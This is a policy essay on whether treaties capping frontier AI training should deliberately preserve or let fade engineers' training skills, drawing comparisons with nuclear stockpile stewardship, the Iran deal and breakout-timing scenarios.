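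A practised team is also easier to watch if it works for a known organisation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research restrictions and separates those for secret projects from those for declared organisations. Inspectors could station auditors in a declared laboratory, review its code and ask employees from several divisions to confirm that no forbidden work was under way. They would first have to discover a secret project, for example through intelligence work or a whistleblower.

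Scher's speculative guess is that making restricted research illegal would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. The number of researchers to watch, perhaps tens of thousands, is small enough to make this plausible. The guess does not cover engineers who run clusters for permitted work, and they would have no reason to stop.

A secret team would also have trouble staying current on its own. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work in small experiments but scale poorly. The team would need to run larger experiments, which are easier to detect, to find out which ideas work at scale.

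If known laboratories keep their engineers employed on permitted work, other countries can watch the engineers more closely but would have less time to respond if they joined a breakout. In the covert illustration, the practised team finishes 792 days sooner than the unpractised one, so inspectors would have to discover it more than two years earlier to have the same time to respond. In the open case with surviving chips, earlier discovery helps little because the country is not hiding anything. Knowing who is on the team would still help others judge how soon it could finish.

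Monitoring researchers would be less useful if AI took over their work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. Such systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections. Countries could then know where every experienced engineer worked and still misjudge how quickly a rival could train a forbidden model.

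## Keeping skills alive on purpose or letting them fade

Treaty negotiators could decide which training skills engineers should keep, or leave that to chance. Governments that limited nuclear testing faced a similar choice. The United States has mostly chosen stewardship, which means deliberately maintaining a capability that an agreement forbids its holder to fully use or test.

### Weapons laboratories without full tests

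In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had evidently prepared during the pause. In a broadcast in March 1962, President Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. His government had studied the idea, he said, and "found it impossible of execution".

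The next year Kennedy needed the Senate's consent to a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on four conditions, later known as safeguards. The government had to continue testing underground, maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and get better at detecting foreign ones. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

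Underground testing did the most to preserve skills. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests came after the 1963 treaty, so designers could still try out new warheads. Staying ready for atmospheric tests was harder because the treaty banned them. The Atomic Energy Commission kept a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and fitted out aircraft as flying laboratories. Its scientists got some practice with the aircraft by observing a solar eclipse in 1965.

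The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and Congress established the Stockpile Stewardship Program the following year. Scientists in the program simulate warheads on supercomputers, study the physics with lasers and X-rays, and run subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The program is meant to show whether ageing warheads would still work, and to retain people who can judge this. It cost about $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s. The wider budget that includes it had grown to about $19 billion by 2024, but this also pays for factories and for rebuilding old warheads.

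The program has worked by its own main measure. The laboratory directors have reported every year since the mid-1990s that they do not need a nuclear test. A National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that the country could maintain its weapons without testing as long as it kept paying for the people and facilities. But JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had warned in 2009 that unstable programs, worsening working conditions and a sense that the mission no longer mattered were putting expertise at risk. An AI team kept on standby with no restart date could have the same morale problems.

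The program has also shown how far simulations can mislead skilled people who cannot check them at full scale. Scientists at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory that cost about $3.5 billion, expected from their simulations to ignite a fusion reaction by 2012, but they did not succeed until December 2022.

Maintaining old warheads gives designers little practice at designing new ones. In 2015 another National Academies committee recommended that the laboratories design and build prototypes that would never enter service. Congress then created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program, which by law must "continually exercise" every skill needed to take a weapon from concept to deployment. It costs tens of millions of dollars a year, well under 1 percent of the weapons budget. The program's success is hard to judge, partly because the laboratories have since begun designing a new warhead,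 the W93, which gives them practice anyway.

AI has a rough equivalent of the subcritical experiment. When Dash and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model for ten steps on the Frontier supercomputer, they used the real machine and software but produced no useful model. The reasons for stewardship apply less well to AI. A country that keeps warheads needs people who understand them because their materials age, whereas a trained model is a file whose parameters will be the same in thirty years. Under a cap, a government would need frontier training skills only to inspect others, to resume training one day or to break out of the cap, and its rivals could not easily tell which purpose it had.

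### The "uninvention" argument

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, and many documents would survive, but building one would partly require reinventing it.

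MacKenzie and Spinardi based this on interviews with weapons designers and on the history of nuclear programs. The designers said that computer programs only approximated an explosion, and that knowing when to trust the results took judgment, which they acquired by comparing predictions with tests. The historical evidence included the Soviet program, whose physicists had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed years of work of their own.

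The best-known counterexample is from the 1960s, when the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published information. They produced a design that experts considered credible, but they never had to build it, so the exercise provides little evidence about manufacturing skills. A crude bomb also takes much less design skill than a compact modern warhead. Lost skill would therefore be a weak barrier to a state that was content with a crude bomb.

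American factories later lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank. When they tried to make it again for old warheads, the new batches had faults. Investigators eventually found that the original process had left in an impurity that the cleaner modern process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down. Because the investigators did work it out, the case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's qualified claim better than the idea that such skills are lost permanently.

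Frontier training would probably be harder to uninvent than warhead design. An engineer can test her judgment on hundreds of small training runs a year, while a weapons designer might have waited a long time for a single test. Universities would also keep teaching people to train small models, so a new generation would learn most of the craft. Only the skills specific to the largest runs, such as keeping 100,000 chips working together, would meet MacKenzie and Spinardi's condition that nobody passes them on. Even for those runs, much of what the last generation learned is in software that would remain after they retire.

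### Research under the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined limits on equipment with limits on practice. American officials estimated that Iran had been two or three months away from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb, and the negotiators wanted to lengthen that time to at least a year and keep it there for a decade. They allowed Iran to enrich uranium to a low level, using about 5,000 centrifuges of its oldest type, and to keep only 300 kilograms of the product.

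Iran insisted on continuing its research into better centrifuges, and the deal allowed it to test a few advanced models in small numbers, with larger tests of up to 30 machines after eight and a half years. For most of that time, Iran could not accumulate the enriched uranium from these tests. The deal was stricter about bomb design and banned even computer modelling of a nuclear explosion. Iranian engineers could therefore stay in practice at enrichment, which also has civilian uses, but not at weapons design, which has none.

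The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. It installed many more advanced centrifuges and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. European governments protested that Iran was gaining knowledge that no later agreement could take away. The press reported in early 2022 that American officials expected a restored deal to give much less than a year's warning, partly because of that knowledge.

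Iran gained most of that knowledge after the agreement had broken down, so the case is not evidence that permitting the research was a mistake. It does show that inspectors can't remove experience the way they can remove machines and uranium, so negotiators have to decide at the start what practice to allow.

### Six ways to shape what engineers practise

The proposals for AI differ in how much practice they would still allow, though none seems to have been designed with skill decay in mind. The ratings below are inferences, and the speeds are guesses, because nobody has measured how fast these skills fade.

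| Option | Skills most likely to fade | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cap, for example 10²² FLOP | Managing long runs and training on hundreds of chips | Over a few years | Scientific models and safety studies that need pretraining |
| Narrow exceptions | Cluster operation and long runs, outside the exempt teams | Over a few years | Larger scientific models |
| Approved techniques only | Inventing and testing new methods | Slowly, as researchers leave | Better and cheaper models for permitted uses |
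| Interviews and employment monitoring | None directly | Depends on what jobs people take | Privacy and freedom to work |
| Hardwired pause | Nearly all training skills | Quickly once the old chips have gone | Replacing the chips and losing most training for science |
| Licensed or international team | Large-run skills, outside the team | Over a few years | Concentration of skill and power |

Suppose the parties lowered the cap on training from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP. On the 384 chips that Hugging Face used for SmolLM3, a run at the new limit would last about 18 hours at 40 percent utilization. A team could stretch it to 18 days only by using 16 chips. Engineers could no longer run long jobs on a fairly large machine. They would keep more of their data skills, since they could still train a billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens. The new cap would also forbid the full runs in *Deep Ignorance*,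 which tested whether filtering data makes a model safer.

Even under a very low cap, engineers who serve existing models or run simulations would keep their skills unless the chips were shut off. Barnett describes a last resort in which states power off or physically disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check them. That would end the income from serving models, and he expects it to make restraint much more expensive. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

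**Narrow exceptions.** A treaty body could limit how often it grants exceptions as well as how large they are. Tatel's findings on occasional practice suggest that frequency matters, so one exempt run every five years should preserve much less skill than one a year. Requiring different institutions to take turns would spread the experience among more people, so a body that wanted skills to fade would do better to give all the exceptions to the same team and accept that this team would stay in practice.

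**Approved techniques.** The list of approved techniques in the draft treaty is the closest of these options to nuclear stewardship. AI engineers would stay with methods from before the agreement, much as weapons laboratories stay near designs they tested before 1992. The draft would also help keep those methods usable, because it bans research into more efficient AI chips and lets the treaty's governing council limit production to replacing ageing chips and modest expansion. An engineer could therefore practise the same recipes on similar hardware for decades, so the list would not suit negotiators who wanted existing skills to fade.

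Under Article IX of the draft, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers working close to restricted topics, tells them where the boundaries are and penalises violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields, with the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. The treaty body could also monitor where these people work.

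Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. They counted 2,708 names on the author lists of six well-known models and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. If the United States and China each interviewed all 5,000 for two hours twice a year, the interviews would take 40,000 hours a year, or about 80 interviewers if each could manage 500 hours. Interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences on the same schedule would take about 1,100 interviewers. Persuading that many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, to report to a foreign government would be much harder than paying for the interviews.

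Monitoring can show governments where skilled people are, but whether those people keep their skills depends on the jobs they take. The commentary on Article IX cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their knowledge. An AI version could keep engineers in practice by paying them to train weather models, or let their skills fade by paying them to retrain for another profession. Engineers would probably be more willing to volunteer for the weather work.

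A clause in Article VIII could have more effect in the long run. It forbids assisting prohibited research, including by "supervising" and "teaching". This ban would come close to meeting MacKenzie and Spinardi's condition for uninvention, because experienced researchers could not pass on the prohibited part of their work. But the clause applies to research, so teaching a colleague to recover a crashed cluster probably wouldn't violate it.

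The **hardwired pause** would replace training-capable chips with inference-only ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the plan, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs. Some could have an approved model's design and parameters built into the circuits, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would phase out the old chips once enough of the new ones were available.

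Engineers would lose little skill at first, because they would still have the old chips. Once those chips were phased out, engineers could not even post-train an existing model. Those maintaining chips with a built-in model would also have no parameters to distribute and few routines to write, so they would lose much of the practice that serving models gives today. Scher and colleagues say an AI chip usually lasts only a few years. If the old chips were gone after five years, a ten-year pause would leave engineers with almost nothing to practise on for the remaining five, apart from the "scientific preserves" that Scher and colleagues consider possible.

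In this plan, lost skill would add relatively little to breakout time, because engineers could prepare while their government obtained chips capable of training. The loss would matter more at the end of the ten years, when everyone would need both new chips and people who knew how to use them. The Mint article lists other drawbacks. Governments would have to find most of the existing chips and watch chip factories closely, and companies that already had frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

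**Licensed or international teams.** A treaty could let a small group continue large training runs under supervision while everyone else stopped. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting their restrictions. Finke cautions that such a project would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with individual states. If the restrictions could end only once a particular state had joined, that state could prolong them by staying out.

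A team could get some of this practice without making a powerful model by training at full scale on scrambled text, from which a model can learn very little, and deleting the parameters afterwards. At $2 per chip-hour, a month on 100,000 chips would cost $144 million. The engineers would practise cluster operation, distributed software and recovery from failures, but not data preparation or evaluation, and they would learn little from the loss curve about a normal run. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody swapped in real text. The draft treaty would forbid the exercise because its limit applies whatever the data, and no published proposal seems to include anything like it.

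### Longer warning or equal readiness

The main argument for letting skills fade is that a breakout would then take longer. In the earlier illustration of an open breakout with surviving chips, a practised team needed 112 days and an unpractised one 493, which would give other countries over a year longer to respond. A government might also be less tempted to break out if its advisers said the first attempt would probably fail.

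The strength of the temptation depends on what each side expects the other to do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with invented numbers. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country races and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival gets there first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too, because winning lowers the risk from 60 to 50 percent. If it expects its rival to hold back, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. Carlsmith adds that real leaders may not believe these risks or act on them.

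On this reasoning, the main danger of stewardship is that it could frighten a rival. A large team that practises frontier runs looks much the same whether or not its government plans to use it, and a rival that expected a breakout would have a reason to move first. Letting the team disperse would reassure the rival only if the rival could see that it had happened, and a government cannot easily prove that its engineers have lost their skills.

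Writers on nuclear disarmament have had much the same argument. In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell proposed that countries abolish their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. If all were equally ready to rebuild, nobody would gain by cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling objected in 2009 that this readiness would make crises more dangerous, because every crisis could start a race to rearm, with each country afraid of finishing second.

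For AI, unequal decay is the best reason to think twice about letting skills fade. Suppose one country breaks out, a rival notices after 60 days and restarts its own program immediately, and both have enough chips ready within a month. Using the same invented figures of 112 and 493 days:

| Who has stayed in practice | Time left to stop the breakout | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 52 days | The one that broke out, by 60 days |
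| Neither country | 433 days | The one that broke out, by 60 days |
| Only the one that breaks out | 52 days | The one that broke out, by 441 days |
| Only the rival | 433 days | The rival, by 321 days |

If skills fade equally in both countries, a country that breaks out of the compute cap has no larger a lead, and its rival has far more time to respond. But if only the country that breaks out has stayed in practice, its rival has little warning and cannot catch up in time. A government that agreed to let its skills fade would be trusting the other side to do the same.

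The imbalance could arise even if every country obeyed the rules, because a country with more supercomputers, larger serving fleets or more scientific exceptions would keep more of its skills. Negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty could at least settle their countries' relative strength by counting warship tonnage, but skill has no such unit. Inspectors could count legal training runs and the people who worked on them, but that would measure how much people had practiced rather than what they could still do.

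Inspectors would also need expertise to check training code against the approved list and to review training data for forbidden improvements, as Scher suggests they could. A disguised run might be obvious only to someone who had trained large models. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar need when it examined Iraq's weapons program in the 1990s, and it drew on specialists from countries that had nuclear weapons. If every country let its skills fade, the treaty body would have few people with training experience to recruit after ten or twenty years.

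But inspectors do not need every frontier skill. They can practise reading training code, checking data and testing models on runs below the cap. Recognising what a very large cluster is doing takes more experience, but a few dozen people with regular access to large clusters might be enough. Keeping them in practice would be much cheaper than keeping whole national teams ready, and would be less alarming if they worked for the treaty body and came from both sides.

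Domestic politics may also favour stewardship. The 1963 safeguards helped win the American military's support for the test ban, and governments might make similar promises to AI companies or armed forces to get a compute cap accepted. Such promises do not always work. In the 1990s the Clinton administration offered the Stockpile Stewardship Program as part of its case for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some opponents doubted that stewardship could replace testing.

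A small international team seems the best compromise on these arguments, provided most of its large training runs are exercises that leave no useful model. It would supply inspectors and preserve some knowledge for a restart, while national teams lost part of their readiness. If the agreement collapsed and members took their experience home, having recruited equally from each side would reduce the imbalance between them but not the loss of warning time.

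### Ending the agreement

How much skill a restart needs depends on how the agreement ends. Finke examined eight international agreements, including arms-control treaties and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none gave specific conditions for ending once its purpose had been achieved. Their exit terms mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

For AI, Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, and those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. If a tenth of a laboratory's staff left each year, 59 percent of the original team would remain after five years and 48 percent after seven.

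Finke expects a successful agreement to raise its compute cap in gradual steps. Engineers could then rebuild their skills as they went, so those skills would need little deliberate upkeep before the restart. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, so reaching it would take six steps if each step tripled the cap. At one step a year, a team would meet the problems of larger clusters one at a time and could fail at a moderate scale before it tried a very large one.

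An agreement that ended because the parties could not agree would be more dangerous. Companies and governments would have reason to hurry, and some would attempt very large runs with people who had never done one. Inexperience would slow them down, which might help, but it could also lead engineers to concentrate on getting the run to work and give less attention to what the model was learning. Finke considers several kinds of condition for relaxing the limits, from expert consensus on safety to an absence of AI accidents, but none concerns whether anyone is still competent to do the training.

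Meeting the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending a halt would require some skills to survive. One condition is a strong field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years. Researchers could hardly build that record without training and testing models, so letting all their skills fade would make the halt harder to end.

The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, relies much less on forgetting. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors audit the data centers, and training happens only in clusters the inspectors have checked.

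Research is transparent under the plan, and Antoine Buteau's summary on his website says many companies and countries get the chance to catch up near the frontier. Skills would therefore spread before the pause began. No country would have a monopoly on experience, so unequal decay of skills would be less of a worry, but more teams could attempt a breakout. The plan has to prevent that mainly by inspecting and controlling chips. Its pause also lasts five years, more than three times the 18.9 months that voluntary cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, though Gan notes that safety research on both sides could make cooperation more attractive.

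AI Futures Project has also proposed ways to slow American companies before any international deal. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use the freed computing power to serve existing models or do safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models several such rules, describes two of the options. One is a temporary pause in which all computing power serves customers. The other sets minimum shares of computing power, in one example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research.

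The pause would leave a company's engineers with only the practice they get from serving models. Under minimum shares, the company could still use 5 percent of its compute for other work. If it had the equivalent of a million H100s, it could put 50,000 on one training run and reach about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. Its engineers would stay in practice at close to full scale, though the company would do fewer such runs.

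But human skill might not matter much by the time Plan A's pause began, because AI would by then match top human experts, presumably including experts in training AI. A government that wanted training skills to fade would have to restrict the models as well as the people, by locking away the models' parameters or preventing anyone from using them for AI research.
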